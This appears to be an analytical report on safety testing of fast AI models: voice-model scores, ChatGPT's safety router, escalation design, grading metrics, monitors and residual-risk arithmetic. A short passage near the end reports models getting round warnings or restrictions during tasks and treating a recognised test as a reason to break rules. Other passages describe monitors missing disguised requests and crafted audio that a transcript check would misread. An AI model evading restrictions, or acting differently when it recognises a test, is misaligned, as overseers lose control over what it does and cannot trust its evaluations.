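OpenAI tested both GPT-Live models against the versions of Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) they replaced. Higher scores are better. The card doesn't define the score, but it is probably the share of replies that a grader judged safe. One set of tests used prompts from people who agreed to share their voice conversations. Both tables start with the subject on which the paid model improved most.

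| Real prompts | GPT-Live-1 | AVM | GPT-Live-1 mini | AVM mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Self-harm | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

For the other set, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and turned them into artificial speech.

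| Synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1 | AVM | GPT-Live-1 mini | AVM mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Mental health | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Self-harm | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Hate | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
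| Personal data | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

On real prompts, GPT-Live-1 improved most on requests for help with illicit behaviour. If the scores are shares of safe replies, it failed on 3% of these prompts, compared with 26% for its predecessor. The free model usually did a little worse than the paid one, and it failed on 8% of real prompts about self-harm, twice the rate of GPT-Live-1.

The reported gains are probably exaggerated because OpenAI built the set of real prompts around cases that Advanced Voice Mode handled poorly, which puts the old model at a disadvantage. If two equally safe models each failed on an independent 5% of requests, a test made up of 100 of the old model's failures and 100 ordinary requests would give the old model about 0.48 and the new one 0.95. The card doesn't include enough detail to measure this effect, but the old model's scores of 0.96 on some subjects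 suggest that the set contained many prompts it could handle.

The same bias makes the emotional reliance result more worrying, because GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, down from 0.88, on a test that should have favoured it. OpenAI says the difference isn't statistically significant but doesn't give the number of prompts. If each reply is treated as a separate pass or fail, and the two models' results as separate samples, a drop of this size would become significant at roughly 270 prompts per model. The test therefore probably used fewer prompts than that, too few to rule out a real decline.

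On synthetic prompts, by contrast, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI explains that its synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous and may include persistent attempts to steer the model. This explanation fits emotional reliance well, because "I'm always here for you" is kind to say once but may be harmful to someone who has stopped calling their friends. A check on one sentence, or even one call, could easily miss this harm, which is a good reason for the longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance that OpenAI announced with the launch.

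Neither table measures how often GPT-Live gives unsafe replies in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose hard prompts and did not weight them by how common they are. The card also does not give separate results for the live checks, such as how often they stop a harmful reply or interrupt a harmless one. An operator who wants to build something similar has a good description of OpenAI's design but no public measure of how well it works.

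OpenAI also ran the tests with delegation switched on, as in the real product. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.5, and the card doesn't show how many test replies involved it. OpenAI assessed GPT-Live's catastrophic risks without delegation and concluded that neither version could plausibly reach its "High" threshold.

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that OpenAI's published comparisons are all with its own earlier voice system. To compare GPT-Live with a voice model from Google or anyone else, an operator would have to play the same spoken prompts to both.

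### GPT-Live-1.1 and voice products built by developers

The July scores predate the newest model, GPT-Live-1.1. It reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October 2026 and became available to developers in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. OpenAI has published a separate system card for it, which is where anyone choosing a voice model now should start.

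Developers can connect GPT-Live-1.1 to a background model of their choice. This weakens one of OpenAI's assurances, because delegated work is only as safe as the model that does it. A company that attaches an open-weight model with weak safeguards can't rely on scores that OpenAI obtained with GPT-5.5. Even in ChatGPT, the background model has changed since July, so the tests need repeating whenever either model changes.

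OpenAI says the API version of GPT-Live-1 gives developers more control over how their voice agents speak and act. Developers may still want their own classifiers, for example to catch bad advice about their products. A text classifier needs a transcript, so they should check early whether the API supplies one or they must create it. OpenAI's July card describes the safeguards in ChatGPT, so developers should ask which of the live interventions also apply to API calls. If a product has to end dangerous calls itself, its developers need to build that feature before launch.

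### What a transcript leaves out

A check that reads only a transcript gives the same result whether a caller says "I'm fine" cheerfully or through tears. It also cannot detect slurred speech after an overdose, a child's voice on an adult's account, or someone shouting in the background. The model's own voice may also sound seductive or mocking even when its words are harmless.

Transcripts also contain errors. If the transcription turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty", a classifier may flag a safe dose, and the opposite error could hide a dangerous one. A speech model that works directly from the audio may interpret the caller correctly while the classifier receives an incorrect transcript. An attacker could exploit this mismatch with audio that is transcribed incorrectly but that the speech model still interprets correctly.

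OpenAI's tests cover only part of this. OpenAI transcribed the real prompts before generating replies, so tone of voice could not affect those results. The synthetic prompts reached the model as speech, but OpenAI generated that speech from text, and it may not sound like a person in distress. GPT-Live processes sound, so it may respond to crying even if a text classifier can't, but neither table shows how reliably it does.

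The red teaming was more relevant to the problem. Testers from inside and outside OpenAI attacked the models without the system-level safeguards, in several languages, using childlike voices, impersonation and distorted audio. OpenAI used the early findings to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and says later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust. It gives no success rates for these attacks, so the size of the remaining risk is unknown.

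Some voice risks are almost impossible to detect from a transcript, which would look normal even if the model started imitating a real person. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, which covers an earlier model that could speak, listed unauthorised voice generation and speaker identification among the risks assessed. GPT-Live uses a fixed set of voices and has safeguards against imitation, but a developer who wants to verify this has to examine the audio.

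A classifier that detects distress or estimates a caller's age could fill some of these gaps, but it would make mistakes because accents, illness and poor phone lines change how people sound. The GPT-4o card also lists "ungrounded inference", meaning conclusions about a speaker that the audio doesn't support, as a risk. It therefore seems wiser to use such a classifier to trigger a gentle question or an offer of support than to end calls or restrict accounts. Developers can test it by recording the same sentences in calm, distressed and childlike voices, with several accents and over a bad line, and comparing the classifier's outputs.

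## Sending risky conversations to a slower model

A product that detects a risky message can escalate it to a slower model that reasons before answering, rather than block it. Only flagged messages wait longer, so a text chat product can use reasoning on them even if using it on all traffic would be too slow. Escalation works only if the detector flags the right messages and the slower model handles them better than the fast one. Most of the public evidence comes from ChatGPT in late 2025, where within weeks the fast model was handling some kinds of distress better than the slower one.

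### How an escalation works

The component that makes the decision is called a router. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier or an activation probe reads the latest message together with the earlier ones and estimates the risk.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the router picks a model suited to that kind of risk and sends it the conversation so far.
3. The product either shows the user that a different model is answering or stays silent about it.
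4. After the reply, the router decides whether the next message goes back to the fast model.

The threshold for escalating a message can be lower than the threshold for blocking it, because a false alarm delays the user's reply instead of refusing it. But false alarms also cost money. Suppose a fast reply takes 400 tokens and an escalated one takes 5,000. Escalating 2% of messages increases the product's total output tokens by 23%. If the slower model keeps its replies to 1,000 tokens, the increase is only 3%, so a moderate reasoning setting makes a low threshold much more affordable.

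The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Someone may write a despairing message and then ask an ordinary-looking question about medicine doses. A router that checks each message alone would send that question back to the fast model. Suppose a conversation contains five risky messages and the router has an independent 80% chance of detecting each one. If it routes each message separately, the slower model answers four of the five on average. If the conversation stays with the slower model after the first detection, the average rises to 4.75. A false alarm would also keep the conversation on the slower model for longer, so the product might switch back after ten messages with no sign of risk.

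### ChatGPT's safety router

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations as one area where ChatGPT's safeguards needed strengthening. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's stated reason was that, in its tests, models trained with deliberative alignment applied safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

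Testing had begun by the end of the month. Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system might switch models on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. Each switch applied to one message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The new model could be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations, so a switch didn't always mean more reasoning.

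Many users objected. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, even paying subscribers couldn't turn the switching off, and one called the menu of models "basically UI theater". In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that ChatGPT still displayed "GPT-4o" after switching to GPT-5. The Decoder described one person's technical review, which found that the router often redirected harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's own persona. Another forum user, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, said an imaginary scenario about company politics had triggered a switch. These reports show that false alarms happened, but they don't measure how often.

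One argument for switching models without telling the user is that a notice could feel like a rejection to someone in distress. It would also show an attacker where the threshold is. But some of the people who complained were emotionally attached to a particular model and noticed the change anyway. A small label naming the model that wrote each reply would not interrupt anyone, and even showing no name is easier to defend than showing the wrong one.

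### How far OpenAI improved the fast model

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that the updated model performed as well as GPT-5 Thinking in these conversations. OpenAI therefore began sending them to Instant, so that people would get help more quickly, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. So for most users, the original practice of escalating these conversations to a slower model ended a month after OpenAI announced it.

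OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August. On difficult conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%. On conversations that showed unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it rose from 51% to 98%. On self-harm, it rose less, from 87% to 93% where the user expressed intent and from 81% to 89% where the user wanted instructions. Extremism was the only one of the 13 categories to get worse, falling from 93.3% to 92.5%.

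OpenAI built these tests around cases its models were handling badly, which exaggerates the improvement, and the same selection probably exaggerated GPT-Live's improvement. Other measurements show smaller improvements. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that undesired replies in real traffic fell by 65% for both mental health and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, while failures on the mental health test fell by about 90%.

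Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The automated scores used a different baseline, so this smaller drop doesn't contradict them. However, the reviewers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so the model may have learned to meet the guides better than it meets clinicians' standards.

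OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card, published on 12 November, includes scores for GPT-5 Thinking on a later run of these tests. The table shows the share of acceptable replies.

| Test | Fast model, August | GPT-5 Thinking | Fast model, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 46.6% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 89.3% | 95.9% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 85.8% | 97.9% | 94.3% |

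In September, the reasoning model outscored the fast one in every row, so escalating to it made sense, although GPT-5 Thinking still failed more than half of the mental health test. By October, the fast model was far ahead on mental health and emotional reliance, while the reasoning model kept its lead on self-harm. OpenAI's claim of equal performance understates the change in the first two areas and seems to overstate the fast model's performance on self-harm. Small gaps may not be meaningful, because the October model scored 93.3% on self-harm intent in the addendum and 89.3% here.

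A short formula shows when a better fast model is worth more than a router:

failure rate with a router = recall × slow model's failure rate + (1 − recall) × fast model's failure rate

On the mental health test, adding a router that recognises 80% of risky conversations to the August model would have lowered the failure rate from 75% to 58%, and even a perfect router would have left it at 53%. The October update lowered it to 6% without a router. On self-harm intent, by contrast, adding the same router to the October model would have cut failures from 10.7% to 5.4%. Real gains would probably be smaller, because the conversations a router misses are likely to be the subtle ones that the fast model also handles badly.

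### The decision to stop in December

On 11 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and stopped automatically switching users on the free and Go plans to reasoning. It said the change was "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by Wired, reports that the change also ended the routing of messages showing signs of distress. OpenAI justified removing that routing by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety benchmarks.

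OpenAI also had commercial reasons to remove the router for free users. According to a source in the same report, the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs more to run. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers and said it might bring it back for free users once the technology improved. These commercial reasons don't refute the safety argument, but they make it worth checking the scores in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

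| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 68.4% | 91.5% | 99.5% |
| Self-harm | 93.7% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 78.5% | 95.5% | 93.8% |
| Help with illicit activity | 85.6% | 95.3% | 82.7% |
| Known jailbreaks | 95.9% | 97.5% | 87.8% |

On the three subjects related to distress, GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning model that OpenAI was replacing, so OpenAI's claim is fair on that comparison. But a router could have sent people to GPT-5.2 Thinking, which did slightly better on self-harm and emotional reliance. By the formula above, a router with 80% recall would have lowered failures on the self-harm test from 6.2% to 4.2%, but raised them on the mental health test from 0.5% to 6.9%. On these numbers, the best policy would have been to escalate conversations about self-harm and leave those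 about delusions and mania to the fast model. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test conversations, so the self-harm gap could partly be chance.

The larger gaps are on illicit activity and jailbreaks, which have little to do with distress. They still matter for routing, because users found signs in September of a second route for requests that might be illegal.

The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that a better fast model improves safety for every message, including those no detector would flag. It also spares users unannounced switches between models. Conversations showing distress had usually gone to Instant since October, so the December change probably took away less than it seemed to.

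Free users lost a fallback in case the fast model got worse. Scores had already fallen in November, when GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the previous version. In its card for that model, OpenAI named routing to safer models as a possible remedy if live measurements were poor. Resistance to jailbreaks then dropped from 97.6% in GPT-5.1 Instant to 87.8% in GPT-5.2 Instant, although OpenAI attributes part of that drop to grading errors. A company with a router already running can redirect conversations on one subject within hours of discovering such a drop, whereas retraining the model takes much longer.

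The benchmarks also don't show how the fast model handles risk that builds up slowly. OpenAI says its hard tests typically use very long conversations, with bad replies from older models inserted in the earlier turns. In October it also reported over 95% reliability on a set of long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. The larger gap is therefore ambiguous conversations, in which the user never states an intention. OpenAI turned to these the following spring.

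### Carrying signals from one conversation to the next

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone hints at suicide on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question on Thursday, ChatGPT can take the hint into account when it answers.

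This suits a fast deployment because a slower model can write the note between conversations, when nobody is waiting, and the fast model only has to read a few extra lines. Reasoning couldn't replace the note, since a model that sees only Thursday's question doesn't know what was said in earlier conversations.

OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations, and by 52% in cases of harm to others. If these are relative increases, the model had previously given the intended response in at most 72% and 66% of those cases. If they are percentage points, the earlier rates were even lower. OpenAI designed the cases to be hard, but the model had missed more than a quarter of them before the improvement, a weakness not revealed by GPT-5.2 Instant's scores of over 93% on the distress tests. OpenAI published no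 matching figures for a reasoning model, so it is unclear whether the old router would have done any better.

The notes can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could make ChatGPT treat someone warily in later conversations, and the person would have no obvious way to find out why. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies generated with and without the notes.

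By September 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence where typically no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every set of conversations, and OpenAI also ran the tests with "safety context", meaning signals combined across conversations. But in ChatGPT's ordinary chat Astra handles only the Pro level, so these results don't show how the fast models that handle most conversations would perform. OpenAI's current help article on ChatGPT's models explains how users choose a thinking level but doesn't mention any switch triggered by a user's distress.

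### When the slower model doesn't arrive, or arrives weakened

A router helps only with the messages it catches, and because distress is rare, a router that catches most of it will also flag many harmless conversations. The slower model must therefore be pleasant and useful in those conversations too. If it lectures people who were only writing a sad story, users will learn to avoid it.

Delay matters more in a crisis than in most other conversations. At 100 tokens a second, a model that reasons for 1,000 tokens keeps the person waiting ten seconds before the reply starts. The product could immediately show a short supportive message and a helpline while the slower model writes the rest, much as GPT-Live keeps talking while another model works.

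Usage limits can undo an escalation. In March 2026, OpenAI made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's current help article says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a user reaches a thinking limit. Someone who has been talking for hours is more likely to reach a limit and may be more likely to need careful handling. Replies that a safety router triggers should therefore not count against the user's allowance, and the fallback model should pass the same tests as the model it replaces.

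Voice had a similar problem. Until September 2026, OpenAI moved Plus and Pro callers to GPT-Live mini once they reached their daily limit. The mini model had done worse on real self-harm prompts in OpenAI's July tests than the model callers started with, so a long call could have ended with the weaker model.

The slower model's thinking time can also drop without any change to the router. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred quicker replies, and accidentally lowered the Extended setting too. It restored that setting on 4 February, more than three weeks later. An operator should log the reasoning-token count for escalated replies separately, so that a drop like this shows up within a day.

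People may also word their messages to avoid or trigger a router, so the fast model has to be acceptably safe without it.

### Products that cannot wait

Escalation is impossible in code completion. Zed's editor has about 64 ms to spare on a typical suggestion, and a slower model would need seconds. The editor can instead withhold a doubtful suggestion, which barely disrupts the programmer because a missing suggestion looks like an ordinary pause. A reasoning model can then review the finished code before the programmer merges it into the project, when a one-minute delay hardly matters.

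An agent that uses tools has to escalate before it acts, since a slower model can't unsend an email that the fast one has already sent. A product that runs offline on a phone may have no second model to call. Some operators have a slower model that is no safer than the fast one. Three separate studies of Qwen3-8B, for example, found more harmful answers with thinking on than off. Operators in this position would do better to improve the fast model or withhold the reply.

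## Testing the fast configuration and estimating the remaining risk

A fast model that has to answer difficult messages itself needs testing in the form users get, with little or no reasoning. Test scores alone don't show how much harm reaches people, because that also depends on how often dangerous requests arrive and how many of the model's failures the other safeguards catch. OpenAI publishes detailed scores for its fast models but much less about these other two quantities, so operators have to estimate much of the remaining risk from their own traffic.

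### Lowest setting for safety, highest for danger

OpenAI's rule in *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) is to test safety at the lowest reasoning setting in use and dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, at the highest. The safety tests cover, for example, how the model responds to self-harm or to requests for help with crime.

Testing for unsafe answers at the lowest effort setting and for hacking ability at the highest is cautious because each test covers the worst case. Suppose a model answers 8% of hard requests unsafely at its lowest setting and 3% at its highest. If most people use the lowest setting, a test at the highest would make the product look much safer than it is. An attacker can pick the highest setting and wait for the answer, so a test of hacking ability at low effort would understate what the attacker could achieve.

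GPT-5.5 Instant is an example of this rule in practice. OpenAI deployed the model at a low reasoning effort in May 2026 but ran its hacking tests at xhigh effort, where it completed 10 of 13 simulated network attacks. GPT-5.4 Thinking completed nine and GPT-5.5 Thinking completed 12. OpenAI therefore treated GPT-5.5 Instant as "High" capability in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It also treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, where the level means a model can give novices meaningful help with known severe threats. No Instant model had reached either level before. The drawback of this caution is extra monitoring of a model that is probably less capable at the setting people use.

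The safety half of the rule is cautious only if reasoning makes the model safer. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmful requests, but Qwen3-8B gave more harmful answers with thinking on. Anthropic avoided this assumption by testing Claude Opus 4.1 both with and without extended thinking. An operator can do the same and use the worse result for each kind of harm.

OpenAI's August scores are for versions of GPT-5.6 that it tuned for chat in ChatGPT, run at the lowest reasoning setting ChatGPT uses. A developer who calls a model through the API with reasoning set to "none" may be running a different version with even less reasoning. The scores are therefore a rough guide to the developer's product, and the developer still has to compare the settings and test the product.

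### What a not_unsafe score measures

OpenAI reports most of its safety results as a score called not_unsafe. A grader checks each answer against OpenAI's policy for the subject, and the score is the share of answers in which it finds no violation. A score of 0.90 means the grader found a violation in 10% of answers.

The score doesn't measure helpfulness. A model that refused every request would score very well, so readers need to consider the result alongside a test of harmless requests. The score also gives every violation the same weight, so a slightly too gory description counts as much against the model as usable instructions for violence.

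In its standard tests, OpenAI grades the last reply in a fixed conversation. For self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, it also runs simulated conversations in which another model plays a persistent user and responds to what the tested model writes. In these conversations, the grader checks every reply, and the score is the share that pass. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its routine release tests in 2025 (*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*).

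Even when the share of good replies is high, many conversations can contain a bad one. If a simulated conversation has ten replies and each fails independently, a score of 0.967 means that 29% of conversations contain at least one bad reply. At 0.901, the figure is 65%. The true figures would probably be lower because failures tend to cluster in certain conversations, but operators should report results both per reply and per conversation.

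OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards to find out whether the model's own behaviour is good enough. If a classifier caught 90% of unsafe answers, a model that fails on 20% of requests would score 0.98 in a combined test, and one that fails on 2% would score 0.998. Someone comparing those scores might not notice that the first model fails ten times as often. However, the published scores don't describe what users see. For graphic sexual content, for example, OpenAI adds a filter in production that the tests leave out.

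As in the voice tests, OpenAI builds the sets around cases that its models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If 2% of real conversations about self-harm are as hard as the test, and a model fails on 10% of those but only 0.2% of the rest, its overall failure rate is about 0.4%, one twenty-fifth of its failure rate on the test.

### From GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6

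GPT-5.5 Instant was more accurate than GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it replaced, but did worse on several safety tests. Scores fell from 0.867 to 0.703 on gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 on disallowed sexual content. OpenAI found both drops statistically significant.

A slower decline is easier to miss. On sexual content involving minors, four successive Instant models scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810, so the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19%. OpenAI tests each new model for significance against the one it replaces, and the last of these drops wasn't significant. An operator who compares each new model only with the previous one can accept a series of small losses. Comparing every new model with the same older one would expose the trend.

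OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice within two months and reversed most of the earlier decline. The August card compares all three versions with the two GPT-5.6 models that replaced them.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
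| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

The last row is the most worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad replies in simulated conversations about self-harm was 9.9%, three times the June update's 3.3%. This erased more than half of the June update's improvement, a drop OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI still released the model, after online experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

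Score differences mean much only within one table, not across system cards. GPT-5.5 Instant's score on hate rose from 0.827 in OpenAI's May card to 1.000 in its August card, while its score on gore fell from 0.703 to 0.604. OpenAI explains that its policies, graders and datasets change over time and that it reruns older models on the latest tests.

Some of the test sets also seem to be very small. All six models in the August comparison scored 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906 on extremism, which are the scores for failing three, four or five of 53 conversations. The hate scores are consistent with a set of 57. With 53 conversations, chance can move a score of 0.93 by about 0.07 in either direction. The new tests for users under 18 may be no bigger. On eating disorders, Sol scored 0.808, up from 0.635 for the June update, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference. If the two results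 are treated as independent samples, a rise that large becomes significant at about 50 conversations per model.

The tests behind "no significant difference" in these cards were often too small to detect a difference, so that result doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

### GPT-6 Luna and the October card

Free users now most likely get GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI published the model's safety results in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October 2026, and Chinese news reports give many of the scores.

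鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol protected against dangerous misuse better than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 0.980, up from 0.954, on requests related to severe biological and chemical threats. Luna also improved. Both GPT-6 models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of how many attempts the attacker had.

Results on more personal harms were worse. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) reports lower scores on self-harm, gore and sexual content. On hard cases testing emotional reliance among users under 18, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the failure rate rose from 7% to 27%.

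Anyone using Luna should check for newer results, because OpenAI lists an addendum to its card for an update on 29 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, covers only Astra and Sol.

One test in the October results measures how often a model gets round a warning or restriction it meets while working. GPT-6 Sol did so in 28% of cases and Luna in 15.9%, down from 34% and 27% for the GPT-5.6 models. These runs used the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI cautions that the models increasingly recognise when they are in a test, and sometimes cite the artificial setting as a reason to break the rule. This problem affects all such tests. A fast model may also recognise a test, but it would leave no reasoning that could reveal this.

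All the scores for Instant models and Luna come from OpenAI, which writes the policies and chooses the test conversations. The independent comparisons by Ri and colleagues and by Li and colleagues mostly cover open-weight models. An outside group could test GPT-6 Luna through the API with reasoning set to "none" and publish the prompts.

### When the model and its monitors fail on the same requests

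OpenAI's May card contains rare evidence of how two layers of protection work together. GPT-5.5 Instant did much worse than the Thinking models on synthetic requests about biological weapons. OpenAI then reran the tests with its automated monitors on. The table shows the results for the hard set. The last column divides the failure rate with the monitors on by the rate with them off.

| Model | Unsafe, model alone | Unsafe, model with monitors | Share of the model's failures that the monitors missed |
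|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10.6% | 2.6% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 18.7% | 5.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.9% | 7.7% | 15% |

The monitors made up for most of the fast model's weakness. Alone, GPT-5.5 Instant failed nearly three times as often as GPT-5.5 Thinking, but with the monitors it failed one and a half times as often. This is encouraging for fast deployments, at least on a subject for which the provider has built good monitors.

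But the monitors missed a larger share of the Thinking models' failures. If the model and the monitors failed independently, that share would be about the same for every model. A likely explanation is that a stronger model fails mainly on the most cleverly disguised requests, which are also the hardest for the monitors to recognise. The results on the easier set only partly fit this explanation. The monitors missed 25% of GPT-5.5 Thinking's failures and 13% of GPT-5.5 Instant's, but only 4% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, so part of the pattern could be due to chance.

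For later models, the August card reports only the models' own scores and refers readers to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the monitors' performance. Results for GPT-6 Luna and the monitors combined would be more useful to someone judging a fast deployment than either set of results alone.

### Estimating what gets through

The earlier cascade example had 10 million requests, of which 1,000 were harmful, and a cascade that missed 14.5% of the harmful ones. A missed request does harm only if the model also answers it unsafely. Let *N* be the number of harmful requests, *m* the share the model would answer unsafely by itself, and *u* the share of those unsafe cases that the cascade misses:

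harmful answers that get through = N × m × u

Suppose the model answers 5% of the harmful requests unsafely, which is 50 requests. If the model and the cascade fail independently, *u* is 14.5%, the same as the cascade's miss rate for harmful requests in general, and about seven harmful answers reach users. If the cascade instead misses half of those 50 requests, 25 harmful answers reach users.

| Share of the model's failures that the cascade misses | Harmful answers that get through |
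|---|---|
| 14.5% (independent failures) | 7 |
| 27% (as with GPT-5.5 Thinking on the hard biology set) | 14 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 100% | 50 |

The last row is the upper limit when the two layers overlap completely. It also applies to any harm that the cascade doesn't look for. If an operator's classifiers cover only weapons and hacking, any dangerous medical advice the model gives will get through.

An operator can measure *u* directly:

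1. Run a large set of harmful requests on the model without the cascade.
2. Collect the unsafe answers.
3. Send each of those requests and answers through the cascade, and count how many pass.

Estimating a *u* of 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 unsafe answers. If a model fails on 5% of harmful requests, getting that many takes about 1,600 requests. Repeating a few attacks with small changes would be easier, but the estimate would mostly apply to those attacks.

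Measuring *u* also shows which improvements are worth making. Suppose 25 of the model's 50 failures get past the cascade. Further training that fixes the other 25 would halve the model's failure rate and improve its published score, but the same number of harmful answers would reach users. Training examples should therefore come first from requests that get past both the model and the cascade.

The formula gives the risk per request, but a determined attacker sends many requests. If the model and the cascade fail independently, each harmful request has about a 0.7% chance of success (5% × 14.5%). Over 100 independent tries, the attacker has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. If the cascade misses half of the model's failures, that chance rises to 92%. For instructions that are dangerous once someone has them, the number of attackers who eventually succeed is a better measure than the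 share of requests that succeed. The attacker would also trigger the cascade about 85 times in 100 tries, so action against accounts is important because it can stop the attacker long before the hundredth try.

### How common dangerous conversations are

The figure of 1,000 harmful requests in the example is invented, and a real estimate depends heavily on the actual number. If harmful requests are ten times as common, ten times as many get through.

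In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, as Particle News reported in *OpenAI says over 1 million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT*.

Multiplying this figure by a failure rate from a test would probably overstate how many people receive a bad response. At the time, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of its suicide-related tests, up from 77% for the previous version. Applying the 9% failure rate to a million people gives 90,000 people a week, but the tests consisted of hard cases, and most people who mention suicide don't write anything that difficult to answer.

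A better estimate would account for how many relevant messages each person sends and how often the model handles an ordinary one badly. If each of the million people sends five such messages a week and the model handles 0.1% of them badly, it gives 5,000 bad replies a week. At 1%, it gives 50,000. Both failure rates are plausible guesses, and the difference between them affects the estimate more than any refinement elsewhere in the calculation.

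Operators can estimate prevalence on their own traffic with a classifier, but they have to correct for its mistakes:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier with 80% recall flags 0.25% of messages. If its false positive rate is 0.20%, the true share of harmful messages is about 0.06%. If its false positive rate is 0.24%, the true share is about 0.01%. An error of 0.04 percentage points in the false positive rate therefore changes the estimate fivefold. This happens whenever the harm is rare, because most flags are then false alarms.

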